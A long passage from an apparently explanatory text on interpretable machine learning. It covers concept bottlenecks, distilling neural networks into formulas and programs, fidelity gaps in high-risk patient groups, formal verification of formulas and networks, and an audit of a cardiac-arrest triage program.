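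Low measured leakage can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) benchmarked four designs and found that one had almost no leakage, but only because it predicted the answer from the image rather than from its concepts.

Some researchers accept a degree of leakage. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that extra information about the task can be useful if developers control it well and the list of concepts is incomplete, but that a concept should never carry information about other concepts. This may be reasonable for identifying birds, but it is much harder to defend where someone has a right to challenge the decision, because people cannot contest an unnamed reason. In the biopsy example, the hospital should add a scan result to the model's inputs instead of letting the tumour grade stand in for it.

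### What a readable last step gives an overseer

A short formula at the end is useful if the concept scores measure what their names suggest. A reviewer can see how much a bone spur counts, object that it counts too much, and verify that a higher spur score never lowers the arthritis grade. A patient who disputes the grade can ask another radiologist whether there is a spur, which is far easier to answer than whether a network has weighted 262,144 pixels correctly.

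None of this covers the step from the x-ray to the scores. A proof about the formula holds even when the scores are wrong. If a network gets each of ten yes-or-no concepts right 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, about 26% of patients will have at least one wrong concept. The formula will use those wrong scores as input, and its neat printed form may make the result look more reliable than it is.

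An overseer should therefore ask for concept labels made image by image and for two tests. One is to cover the part of the image that a concept describes and see if the concept's score changes. The other is to replace the scores with the true labels and see if the decisions get better or worse. Worse decisions are a clear sign of leakage, although a model can pass this test and still leak.

The seizure score has the same structure as a concept bottleneck, except that trained EEG readers supply the findings. A reader can defend a judgement by pointing to the discharge on the recording, which isn't possible with a network's score. A hospital that uses a network for this step can keep some of that accountability by having a specialist confirm the concepts whenever a decision is serious or disputed. For concepts that are measurements, the hospital may not need a network. Cortacero and colleagues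 suggest using Kartezio's outlines to measure a tumour's size and its distance from the edge of the removed tissue. A formula based on those two numbers would let people inspect every step from the pixels to the decision.

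## Programs that imitate a trained network

In a concept bottleneck, a network still supplies the scores that the readable last step uses. Distillation can remove the network altogether. Developers first train a network, called the teacher, then fit a formula or program to its outputs instead of to the recorded outcomes. If the copy is good enough, they can switch the teacher off.

### Querying, fitting and checking

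The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect inputs, such as patient records. They can be real or made up, because nobody needs to know the true outcome.
2. Run the network on each input and record its output.
3. Search for a short formula or program that reproduces those outputs.
4. Measure fidelity, the agreement between copy and network, on new inputs.
5. Either put the copy into use, or keep using the network and offer the copy as an explanation.

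For yes-or-no decisions, fidelity is usually the share of cases in which the program and the network agree. For numerical outputs, it can be an R² calculated against the network's predictions instead of the true values.

A copy's fidelity, meaning how often it agrees with the network it imitates, limits how far its accuracy can differ from the network's. If a network is wrong in 10% of yes-or-no cases and the copy disagrees with it in 2%, the copy's error rate is between 8%, if every disagreement corrects a mistake, and 12%, if every disagreement adds one.

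A formula that imitates a network removes the black box from a decision only if it replaces the network. If a bank uses the formula to decide on loans, the printed formula is the actual rule, and a refused applicant can check the arithmetic. The formula is only a post-hoc explanation if the network still makes the decisions, and Rudin's objections to such explanations then apply.

The network still makes every decision, even when the explanation of it is more accurate. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) presents software that can fit a formula to a network's outputs around a single case. On eight datasets, these formulas matched the network better than the straight-line approximations of LIME, a popular explanation method.

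### How 98% fidelity can hide a dangerous gap

Suppose an emergency department has a network that decides which patients need immediate treatment, and developers copy it into a short triage program. Low blood pressure usually comes with a fast pulse, and the program has a rule for that combination. A few patients have low pressure and a slow pulse, for example because of a heart block or an overdose of heart medication. The network sends most of them for immediate treatment, but the program has no rule for them. These are invented results for 10,000 test patients:

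| Patients | Number | Disagreements | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure and slow pulse | 200 | 160 | 20% |
| Everyone else | 9,800 | 40 | 99.6% |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 98% |

The small group makes up 2% of the patients but accounts for 80% of the disagreements. If the network is right about those 160 patients, the program leaves them in the waiting room when they are seriously ill, and the overall figure of 98% doesn't show this.

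Searches for short programs tend to produce this kind of gap. In the triage grammar described earlier, another "if" with two tests takes eight more lines. With a penalty of 0.01 per line, the new rule increases the total penalty by 0.08 but reduces disagreement by at most 0.016. The search will reject it, even though a doctor would consider it essential.

Reviewers should ask how closely the copy matches the network within each high-risk group of patients, and doctors should define those groups before seeing the results. The developers can generate thousands of synthetic patients with low blood pressure and a slow pulse and run the network on them. This thoroughly tests whether the copy matches the network, but not whether the network is right about such patients, who may have been rare in its training data.

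Another remedy is to choose the copy based on how people will use it. *Recovery-Directed Symbolic Distillation of Neural Likelihoods* (2026) does this for a model of how people make quick choices. Psychologists use that model to estimate each person's parameters, so the search favours formulas that recover the right parameters. In triage, the equivalent would be counting a missed emergency as, say, 50 ordinary disagreements.

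### Symbolic metamodels

Alaa and van der Schaar (2019), in *Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels*, distil any black box that they can query. They start from a theorem by the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, which states that sums and functions of one variable are enough to build any continuous function of several inputs:

$$g(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i=0}^{r} g_i^{\text{out}}\Bigl(\sum_{j=1}^{d} g_{ij}^{\text{in}}(x_j)\Bigr)$$

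The one-variable functions are Meijer G-functions, a family with adjustable numerical parameters. Different settings give $e^{-x}$, $\log(1 + x)$, cosines and powers. Gradient descent can therefore adjust the form of the formula as well as its constants, without an evolutionary search. In practice, the method uses a simpler structure with one curve per input plus curves for products of two inputs, which resembles an explainable boosting machine.

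Alaa and van der Schaar tested the method on 2,000 breast-cancer patients from a UK registry. An XGBoost model with five inputs predicted death within five years with an AUROC of 0.833, compared with 0.762 for PREDICT, the risk equation doctors most often use. They then extracted a formula from the XGBoost model and wrote that it would let doctors use the accurate model. But their main text gives no AUROC for the formula, so these results don't show how much of the improvement over PREDICT the formula keeps.

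This omission is serious because the method rescales every input to between 0 and 1 and samples uniformly across that range. A 25-year-old with an enormous tumour and dozens of affected lymph nodes therefore counts as much as a typical patient. A formula can match the black box well on average over these points but poorly for most real patients.

NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2019, but its reviewers also noted the limited evaluation and asked what justified calling the formulas interpretable. *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions* (2023) argues that, in practice, training is very unlikely to produce parameters that correspond to a readable function. Its own method returns to genetic programming to find the expression's form and uses gradient descent only for the constants.

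### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks build the same theorem into the network itself. Where an ordinary network has a weight on every connection, a Kolmogorov–Arnold network has a learned curve, and each unit simply adds up the results:

$$y_j = \sum_i \varphi_{j,i}(x_i)$$

The curves start as splines, which are smooth curves made of joined pieces. After training, developers can plot each curve and replace it with a familiar function such as a sine or a square. Replacing all the curves turns the network into a formula.

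The usual method fits each curve separately, which is unreliable because different functions can look the same over a short range. For example, 8(1 − cos(*x*/2)) stays within 0.021 of *x*² between −1 and 1, but at *x* = 10 it equals 5.7, while *x*² equals 100.

*In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual method of extracting a formula from these networks often returned a different one after a small change in the random seed or the network's settings. Its alternative puts each candidate function into the network, retrains the whole network briefly and keeps the candidate with the lowest overall error. In the best case, this cut the median test error by 99.8%, and the formulas became more consistent. The tests used known physics equations. With noisy patient data, more formulas would probably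 fit about equally well.

### Formulas from the parts of a network

In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues copy a network piece by piece. They use graph networks, which represent objects as points and their interactions as connections. One small network computes a message for each pair of connected objects. The graph network adds up the messages that reach each object, and a second small network turns the sum into a prediction. A penalty during training keeps the messages short. Symbolic regression then finds one formula for the messages and another for the final step.

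Splitting the problem in two makes the search far easier. If each part has a billion candidate formulas, a direct search has to consider 10¹⁸ combinations, but fitting the parts separately means considering only two billion formulas.

The team used this method to predict how densely dark matter clusters in a simulated universe. Their formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one that scientists had designed by hand. They then removed the densest 20% of the clusters from the training data and repeated the process:

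| Model | Error on training data | Error on the densest clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula was less accurate than the network on familiar data but much more accurate on unfamiliar data. Imitating the network closely on the densest clusters would have reproduced its errors there. Cranmer and colleagues took the formula's form from the network but refitted its constants to the original data, so it is not a pure copy.

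Tan and colleagues found something similar with the Lorenz equations, a chaotic system. The network predicted best on the single training trajectory, but the formulas extracted from it had much lower errors on 200 new trajectories. In both cases, the data came from simulations of physical laws, which short formulas describe well, but hospital admissions and loan defaults may not follow any such law.

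### How much accuracy survives

In *Graph Symbolic Distillation*, Yao, Reuter and Xu (2026) took on a harder problem from chemistry. They used 1,679 examples to predict how strongly molecules stick to metal surfaces. Their graph network had a typical error of 0.19 electronvolts in cross-validation. A distilled formula with 1,912 terms had a test error of 0.23, and one with 801 terms had 0.27. The formulas kept most of the network's accuracy but were too long for anyone to read in full.

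The team then cut the 801-term formula down to two main components that fit on a few lines. This raised the error, measured on all the data including the training examples, from 0.21 to 0.66. Symbolic regression without a network reached 0.69 with four components, so imitating the network hardly reduced the error at a readable length. The errors for the energy released when a molecule dissolves in water were similarly close, at 1.81 kilocalories per mole for the short distilled formula and 1.87 for direct symbolic regression.

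One advantage of the short distilled formulas was that they kept track of which atoms touch which, whereas direct symbolic regression received only averages over the whole molecule and surface. For molecules attached at three or more points, the distilled formula was closer to the true value than the directly fitted one in 56 of 88 cases.

Yao and colleagues add that a copy has the same limits as the network it imitates, since it can't recover an interaction the network couldn't represent. Distillation doesn't remove the trade-off between accuracy and length, because copying a network can't produce a short, accurate formula if none exists.

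### Programs that drive a car

A controller, such as a program that steers a car or adjusts a ventilator, makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the next situation. Controllers are harder to copy than models that make single predictions, because one small mistake by the copy can lead to situations the original network never encountered. If the copy drifts towards a wall, recordings of the original driving well in the middle of the road do little to show it how to recover.

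The usual solution, an algorithm called DAgger, lets the copy control the system and records the situations it reaches. It then runs the teacher on those situations, adds the actions the teacher would have taken to the training data and fits the copy again.

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, used this idea in a car-racing simulator called TORCS. They restricted the programs to if-then branches between PID controllers, a standard engineering method that corrects a deviation according to its current size, its recent total and how fast it is changing. One of the resulting programs controls acceleration. When the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, the program aims for an engine speed of 0.44 on the simulator's scale, and otherwise for 0.40. These are the average lap times on two tracks:

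| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Program copied from the network | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Program found without the network | 2:07.09 | None in 12 hours |

On the easier track, the program was 13% slower than the network it imitated, and on the harder one it was 45% slower. Without the extra situations that came up when the program itself drove, the search found no program that could finish a lap on either track.

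The program drove more smoothly, however, and finished on all four tracks that neither driver had trained on, while the network crashed on every one. This difference may be due as much to how the team trained the network as to any general advantage of programs. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) re-examines the TORCS experiments and argues that such benchmarks are a poor measure of how well programs generalise.

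Verma and colleagues also proved properties of the program for all inputs. If the engine speed changes by less than 0.006 in total over the last six readings, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. They also proved limits on the commands, such as steering values between −101.08 and 101.08, but concede that these are not very useful because the simulator restricts all commands to a fixed range anyway. They did not prove that the car stays on the track.

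### Decision trees that copy a game player

VIPER, from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, copies a network into a decision tree. It gives more weight to situations in which a wrong action would be costly:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the total reward the teacher would collect from situation *s* onward, and $Q(s,a)$ is the total if someone takes action *a* first and the teacher then takes over. In the video game Pong, the weight is close to zero while the ball is far away, because any wrong move can still be corrected, and high when the ball is about to pass the paddle.

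Bastani and colleagues show why a program's rate of agreement with the network it copies, called the teacher, is a poor measure of how well it performs. In their example, a long corridor has a large prize through a side door on the left and a slightly smaller prize at the far right end. The teacher walks left and turns at the door on its 100th step. A copy that always walks left agrees with the teacher on 99 of the 100 steps but misses the door and wins nothing, while one that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere and wins nearly as much as the teacher.

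The trees performed almost as well as the networks, but some were large:

| Task | Network's score | Tree's score | Nodes in tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong (maximum 21) | 21.0 | 21.0 | 769 |
| Simplified Pong (maximum 250) | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart (maximum 200) | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| Making a simulated cheetah run | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

Without the weights, the Atari tree needed 7,967 nodes to reach the same score. The tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers, so it did not have to interpret the screen. On the cheetah task, the hardest of the four, the tree achieved 96% of the network's score but was far too large to read.

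### What a solver found in a perfect player

In simplified Pong, a ball bounces off three walls and the player has to keep it from passing the paddle on the fourth side. The network had a perfect average over 50 games, and the 31-node tree played perfectly too. The team then used an automatic solver to check every possible starting position in the upper half of the screen. It found that when the ball started near the edge, the tree could swing the paddle back and forth and miss it.

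The network handled that case correctly, so the flaw came from the copying. The team added one rule at the top of the tree and ran the solver again, which proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses as long as the ball's vertical speed stays above a set minimum. The team could not tell whether the network had other flaws.

The proof for the pole-balancing tree is weaker. It shows only that the pole stays up for the first ten steps of a 200-step task, under a simplified, linear version of the physics. The team also wanted to prove that the system settles into balance, but neither the network nor the tree had this property, since a pole can wobble indefinitely without falling. They had to train a new tree to imitate a controller from classical engineering instead, and the proof for that tree covers only small disturbances and approximate physics.

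Nobody has an exact model of how patients respond to treatment, which would be a hospital's equivalent of the game's rules. The solver could still prove what a triage program does for each combination of vital signs, but it could not prove that the patients will recover.

### When imitation beats learning from the data

Imitation helps most when the data give little guidance about individual decisions. A racing program trained on lap times gets only the information that a lap was slow, while a trained network can supply a suitable action for every moment. In the pole-balancing task, a method that trained a tree without copying a finished network scored only 104.3 out of 200 after 200,000 attempts.

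A teacher can also reduce noise. If 100 patients have the same findings and a true risk of 20%, the share who fall ill will typically differ from 20% by about 4 percentage points. A network trained on 30,000 similar patients may give all 100 a risk close to 20%, which is a steadier target for a formula. The benefit depends on the teacher having information that the formula would otherwise lack. Tan and colleagues trained a network on only ten measurements of a physical system, but also built the system's governing equation into its training. The network could then generate as many further data points as the symbolic regression needed. A network trained on the same 300 patients as the formula has no such advantage, and the formula may copy its mistakes.

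Direct search has also improved since 2018. In *Discovering Symbolic Policies with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Landajuela and colleagues (2021) search for short control formulas and score each one by the reward it earns. Across eight standard control tasks, their formulas ranked better on average than seven deep-learning methods. For tasks with several simultaneous actions, though, they still start from a trained network and replace its outputs one at a time. *Multi-Objective Genetic Programming for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reports competitive results for controllers evolved without a teacher, especially when rewards come late. Newer methods can train a small decision tree directly by trial and error, which avoids losing accuracy when copying a network.

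The case for imitation is weaker for triage, credit and bail than for racing, because the data usually include a recorded outcome for each case and symbolic regression can fit those outcomes directly. Developers who already have a good network can easily try both, fitting one formula to the outcomes and another to the network's predictions. They should then compare the two formulas on the true outcomes of new cases, not on fidelity to the network, since the formula fitted to its predictions will almost always match it more closely.

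## What can be proved about a formula or program

Short formulas and programs are well suited to proofs that cover every input in a stated range, but some other models allow such proofs too.

### Properties worth asking for

An auditor first has to write the desired behaviour as a mathematical condition. Five conditions cover many practical demands, with *f* for the model's output and $x_i$ for one of its inputs:

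| Property | What must hold for every input in the range |
|---|---|
| Bounded output | $l \le f \le u$ for chosen limits *l* and *u* |
| Monotone response | $\partial f/\partial x_i \ge 0$, so the output never falls as $x_i$ rises |
| No undefined values | No division by zero, and no logarithm of zero or a negative number |
| Limited sensitivity | $\lvert\partial f/\partial x_i\rvert \le L$ for a chosen limit *L* |
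| Sane extrapolation | The other conditions still hold some distance beyond the data |

A sensitivity limit would have caught the flaw in Chen and colleagues' stroke formula. When its other two inputs are 0, the score changes at a rate of up to about 25 per year of age near age 30, and a change of 1 is enough to reverse the prediction. Differentiating the formula gives this rate without any patient data.

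### One formula worked through

Suppose a search returns the following urgency score, based on two laboratory values. In this hospital, *x* lies between 0 and 4 and *y* between 0 and 3.

$$f(x,y) = 0.2 + 0.5\ln(1+x) - \frac{0.3x}{y+1}$$

Interval arithmetic is a simple way to bound the score. It replaces each number in the calculation with a range:

1. 1 + *x* lies between 1 and 5, so 0.5 ln(1 + *x*) lies between 0 and 0.80.
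2. 0.3*x* lies between 0 and 1.2, and *y* + 1 lies between 1 and 4, so the fraction lies between 0 and 1.2.
3. The lowest conceivable score is 0.2 + 0 − 1.2 = −1.00, and the highest is 0.2 + 0.80 − 0 = 1.00.

These steps also prove that the score is always defined in this range, because *y* + 1 is never zero and 1 + *x* is always positive. But at *y* = −1, the formula divides by zero. Some databases use −1 to mark a missing value, so the software has to catch these entries before applying the formula.

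To see how the score responds to each input, we need its derivatives:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = \frac{0.5}{1+x} - \frac{0.3}{y+1}, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial y} = \frac{0.3x}{(y+1)^2}$$

Interval arithmetic bounds the derivative in *y* between 0 and 1.2, which proves that the score never falls as *y* rises. The derivative in *x* lies between −0.2 and 0.425 and takes both signs, so the score is not monotone in *x*. With *y* = 0, the score rises until *x* reaches 0.67 and then falls, from 0.25 at *x* = 1 to −0.20 at *x* = 4. If a high *x* is a danger sign, the formula ranks some of the sickest patients last.

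The hospital could still use the formula for the smaller group with *y* of at least 2. For that group, the derivative in *x* is at least 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so the score never falls as *x* rises. The derivatives also limit the effect of measurement errors. Within the original range, an error of 0.1 in *x* changes the score by at most 0.043, and the same error in *y* changes it by at most 0.12.

Beyond the original range, the fraction grows in proportion to *x* while the logarithm grows more and more slowly. A patient with *x* = 20 and *y* = 0 would get a score of −4.3.

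### Why the interval bound is loose

The true range of the score is about −0.20 to 0.70, less than half as wide as the interval bound. The lower bound of −1.00 combines *x* = 0 in the logarithm with *x* = 4 in the fraction, but no patient has both values at once. This dependency problem also makes interval arithmetic put *x* − *x* between −4 and 4, although it is always 0. The bounds on the derivatives above are exact because no derivative contains the same input twice.

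A loose bound can still prove a property, but it cannot disprove one. If the hospital requires every score to stay below 0.8, the formula meets the requirement, but an upper bound of 1.00 doesn't show this. Splitting the range of *x* into equal pieces and bounding each piece separately gives a better answer:

| Pieces | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −0.45 | 0.85 |
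| 4 | −0.31 | 0.78 |
| 8 | −0.25 | 0.74 |
| True range | −0.20 | 0.70 |

Four pieces are enough to prove that every score is below 0.8.

Triage programs that only compare inputs with thresholds are even easier to check. Three thresholds divide an input into four ranges, so a program with three thresholds on each of four vital signs, plus two yes-or-no signs, has at most 4⁴ × 2², or 1,024, distinct cases. A computer can check them all in an instant, and the result is exact.

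Programs that mix branches with arithmetic, such as those from Brush, need an extra check at every threshold. The rule "if *x* is at most 2 then *x*, else *x* − 1" rises with *x* on both branches, but its output drops from 2 to 1 just after *x* passes 2. An auditor who looks only at the derivatives will miss the drop.

### Building the properties into the search

An audit of a finished formula may only lead to its rejection, so it makes sense to check for the desired properties during the search. Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues did this with genetic programming in *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression* (2021). The user states conditions on the output and its derivatives, for example that friction must not increase with temperature. The algorithm checks every candidate formula with interval arithmetic and assigns the worst possible error to any that might break a condition, so those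 candidates have little chance of becoming parents.

The team used 19 known formulas from physics and engineering, each with and without added noise, and four sets of real measurements. They checked the final formulas at a million random points. None of the ordinary searches met the conditions in every run, and even a little noise made violations more likely. With few exceptions, the constrained searches met the conditions most of the time.

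The constraints usually reduced accuracy, however. The table shows the median test R² on the real measurements, for the version of genetic programming that fits its constants:

| Data | Formula, no constraints | Formula with constraints | Polynomial with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction, moving | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Friction, static | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Stress in hot aluminium | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
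| Cars | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

This version was more accurate without constraints on 32 of the 42 datasets. The constraints also made the search take about five times as long. Kronberger and colleagues had hoped the constraints would improve accuracy, since correct background knowledge ought to help with noisy data. They suspect that the search converged too slowly, lost variety or rejected good formulas because of loose bounds, but could not say which mattered most. For example, loose bounds would cause a search that required scores below 0.8 to reject the urgency score above.

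The polynomials in the last column show that the constraints are not always the cause of lower accuracy. A different algorithm fitted them under the same conditions, and they were significantly more accurate than the constrained formulas. But they are hard to read, because a polynomial of degree eight in five inputs has 1,287 terms.

The constrained formulas behaved better outside the range of the data. For static friction, many of the unconstrained formulas tended towards infinity at temperatures near zero. A company that expects to use a model outside the range of its data may therefore accept a lower R² within that range.

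In *Using Shape Constraints for Improving Symbolic Regression Models* (2021), Haider, de Franca and colleagues replaced outright rejection with a penalty for each broken condition, which the search minimises alongside the error. A formula that almost meets the conditions can then stay in the search and improve. On textbook physics problems, all of their algorithms found formulas that met every condition, and the constraints improved extrapolation. The penalties still depend on interval bounds, which can overstate a violation. If the urgency score had to stay between 0 and 1, its penalty would be about 1.00, five times the true violation of 0.20.

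Limiting what the search can produce can also guarantee a property. *DiscoverDCP* (2025) allows only operations and combinations that keep a formula convex (its curve never bends downwards). No candidate needs a separate check, but the search may miss an accurate convex formula that its rules don't allow.

A training constraint guarantees only the property it states. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) audits tree models that predict how the ground spreads sideways in an earthquake. Forcing the models to be monotone made them meet one of four requirements. They still violated the other three, which involved thresholds and combinations of conditions. Developers therefore need to check the finished model even if they trained it under constraints.

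### Learning from counterexamples

An interval bound can show that a formula might break a rule, but not for which patient. Krawiec and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming*, used a solver to find such cases. The solver is a program that decides whether a set of mathematical conditions can all hold at once. The search works like this:

1. Genetic programming evolves candidates and scores them on a set of test cases.
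2. The solver looks for an input on which a promising candidate breaks the specification.
3. If it finds one, the search adds that input to the test cases, so later candidates gain by handling it correctly.
4. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the candidate is correct and the search can stop.

Suppose the rule is that the urgency score must never fall as *x* rises. The solver could return two patients with *y* = 0, one with *x* = 1 and a score of 0.25, the other with *x* = 4 and a score of −0.20. Every later formula would then be tested on this pair. Krawiec and colleagues used this method on standard program-synthesis problems and typically obtained correct programs faster, and with fewer tests, than with competing methods.

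Błądek and Krawiec (2019) adapted the method to symbolic regression, where a formula must fit measurements as well as obey rules. The method can also enforce symmetry, which the interval method of Kronberger and colleagues does not support. According to *Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression With Formal Constraints* (2023), the method is exact if it finishes successfully. There is less evidence about its effect on accuracy for difficult problems. Kronberger and colleagues left out the three problems from the 2019 experiments because their own system solved them easily.

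The solver is the main limit on what can be proved. *Symbolic Regression Driven by Training Data and Prior Knowledge* (2020) warns that each query takes a lot of computing, and that solvers do not fully support functions beyond basic arithmetic and can return wrong answers. Even the logarithm in the urgency score could therefore be a problem. The paper's method checks the rules only at selected points, which takes less computing but can miss a violation between them. Helmuth, Pantridge and colleagues (2024), in *Generational Computation Reduction in Informal Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming*, drop the formal rules and draw the counterexamples from ordinary training data, so their method gives no proof of the result.

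In *SEVerA* (2026), a language model proposes code, and the verifier of Dafny, a programming language designed for proofs, checks it. *A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery* (2026) searches for formulas that prove a controlled system will settle down. It builds the conditions for such a proof into the search, so the formulas need no separate check afterwards. The paper notes that checking a neural network for the same purpose can take far more computing.

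### Where proofs become hard

Proving that a formula is monotone means finding the lowest value of its derivative over the input range. Haider and colleagues point out that this is often NP-hard for non-linear formulas, so the time needed can grow very quickly with the number of inputs. If each input's range is split into eight pieces, one input gives eight boxes to check, and ten inputs give about a billion. Short formulas are easier to check because usually only the inputs that appear more than once need splitting.

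Some questions about formulas cannot be answered by any general method. To confirm that an equation does not depend on a certain input, the checker in *Read Before You Fit* (2026) simplifies the derivative with respect to that input and requires it to be zero everywhere. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can always decide whether an expression is zero everywhere if it may combine arithmetic, sines, exponentials and absolute values with constants such as π. An algorithm does exist for expressions that use only the four arithmetic operations, though it can be extremely slow.

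Richardson's theorem rarely prevents an audit of a short formula, because an auditor usually asks about a limited range of inputs and can leave some margin. If a continuous formula stays clearly below a limit, splitting the range into small enough pieces will eventually prove it. The difficult cases are formulas that just touch the limit. Programs in a general language such as Python raise a similar problem, because no algorithm can predict what every possible loop will do. The triage grammar avoids this problem because it has no loops.

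Rounding matters most when a property only just holds. The urgency score is monotone in *x* for *y* ≥ 2 only because 0.5/5 − 0.3/3 is exactly 0. A computer that rounds its bounds outwards for safety will get a tiny negative number, and the proof will fail. A more practical danger is that the software stores 0.3004 while the report prints 0.3. The derivative at *x* = 4 and *y* = 2 is then slightly negative, so the property holds for the printed formula but not the one in use. Auditors should insist on a proof for the stored constants.

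### How far neural networks have caught up

Proofs about neural networks use many of the same ideas. A verifier passes ranges through the network layer by layer and splits the problem when the bounds are too loose. The best tools pass linear expressions in the inputs instead of plain ranges, which tracks some dependencies that interval arithmetic ignores.

These tools compete every year. The 2025 competition had 8 teams and 25 benchmarks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A year later there were 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample.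 These are some of its results:

| Networks | Inputs | Learned numbers | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings | 5 | 13,000 | 100% |
| Sentence classification | 30 | 4,000 | 100% |
| Large image network (VGG16) | 150,528 | 138 million | 100% |
| Image networks for 100 classes | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 61.5% |

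Network size alone doesn't determine how hard a question is. Some VGG16 questions allow only a single pixel to change, and the transformer benchmark excludes questions that a basic method could already answer. It also excludes most questions with known counterexamples, so it is poor at exposing false proofs. That is a reason for caution about another tool, ACT, which reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions.

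The seizure network, with 39 inputs and about 68,000 learned numbers, is small by these standards. But most of the image questions concern tiny changes to one picture, whereas a hospital would want a guarantee for all patients. Benchmarks that cover a whole range of input values tend to use networks with few inputs. In one, α,β-CROWN settled all 12 questions, each covering every state a control system can be in, but none of the systems has more than six inputs. With 39 inputs, a proof for all patients could be much harder.

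Verifiers can also test networks for monotonicity. In a new benchmark on the aircraft networks, four tools found counterexamples for all 50 questions. In another benchmark on networks that manage computer systems, α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties, including some monotonicity conditions. Developers can also make a black box monotone from the start. Haider and colleagues explain that XGBoost does this by passing upper and lower limits down to later splits in its trees.

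Networks that are easier to verify also tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained to be provably robust. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, two such networks classified 84% and 85% of the images correctly, while ordinary networks exceed 95%. The verifier could guarantee a correct answer under tiny changes in brightness for only 66% and 60% of the images.

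The advantage of formulas is therefore largely a matter of degree, but it is clearer when someone has to check the proof. A verifier is a large program that can contain errors. The fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, but its developers had Claude Code, an AI coding tool, write it over two months. An auditor who relies on such a tool has to trust code that few people may have read.

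Numerical precision adds to the problem. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove the property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The organisers tightened this rule in 2026 and eventually want every tool to produce a proof that other software can check. By contrast, the proof that the urgency score never falls as *y* rises is one line of algebra that anyone who has taken calculus can check.

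### A true property and a true claim about patients

Even a flawless proof shows only that a model meets a condition, not that the condition is right. For example, an auditor might require that a higher body temperature never lower a patient's urgency score. This condition is wrong because a dangerously low temperature is also an emergency. A search could still find a formula that provably meets it, and that formula would never rank a very cold patient above an otherwise identical patient with a normal temperature.

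The proof that the urgency score never falls as *y* rises also assumes that *x* stays the same. In real patients, the two may change together. If *y* rises from 0 to 0.2 while *x* rises from 1 to 4, the score drops from 0.25 to about 0. A doctor told only that the score "rises with *y*" will be confused by this drop. The proof also does not show that lowering *y* would help the patient, since *y* may be a symptom of the illness rather than a cause.

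As with the concept scores from x-rays, a proof cannot show that the inputs are right, so hospitals and banks still need to compare the model's predictions with what later happens to their patients and borrowers.

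## What an auditor can read from a model, and what stays hidden

A proof can only establish whether a model has a property that someone thought to check. Reading the model is one way to find properties to check, and it works best when the program is short enough to read line by line.

### Auditing a program for cardiac-arrest risk

Aldeia and colleagues trained Brush to reproduce the CART triage score from 77 inputs and printed one of the resulting programs as an example. With the names written out and the layout condensed, it looks like this:

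```
 1  if breathing rate ≥ 21:             1.00
 2  else, if diastolic pressure ≥ 50:
 3      if heart rate ≥ 140:            0.39
 4      else, if heart rate ≥ 110:
 5          if age ≥ 70:                0.39
 6          else:                       −5233.87
 7      else:                           1.00 − diastolic pressure
 8  else, if age ≥ 69:
 9      if age ≥ 71:                    0.39
10      else:                           age − heart rate
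11  else:                               −189.94 / oxygen saturation
```

A logistic function turns the value on the right into a probability, so 0 becomes 50%, 0.39 becomes 60% and 1.00 becomes 73%. This is the probability that the patient has at least 12 CART points, not the probability of a cardiac arrest.

A 45-year-old patient breathes 18 times a minute and has a heart rate of 150, a diastolic pressure of 45 and an oxygen saturation of 90%. Line 1 doesn't apply because 18 is below 21, line 2 because 45 is below 50, and line 8 because the patient is under 69. That leaves line 11, which divides −189.94 by the oxygen saturation of 90 to get −2.11, or a risk of 11%.

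Oxygen saturation shouldn't be in this program, because the CART score doesn't use it. Aldeia and colleagues noticed the term and suggest it may be an artifact. The term also changes the risk in the wrong direction, with predicted risk falling from 12.6% at a saturation of 98% to 8.5% at a dangerously low 80%.

A reviewer should next ask whether the term ever changes a decision. It doesn't at a cut-off of 50%, because line 11 never produces a risk near that high. But if a hospital lowers the cut-off to 10% to catch more patients, line 11 flags people with a saturation of 87% or more and clears those at 86% or less.

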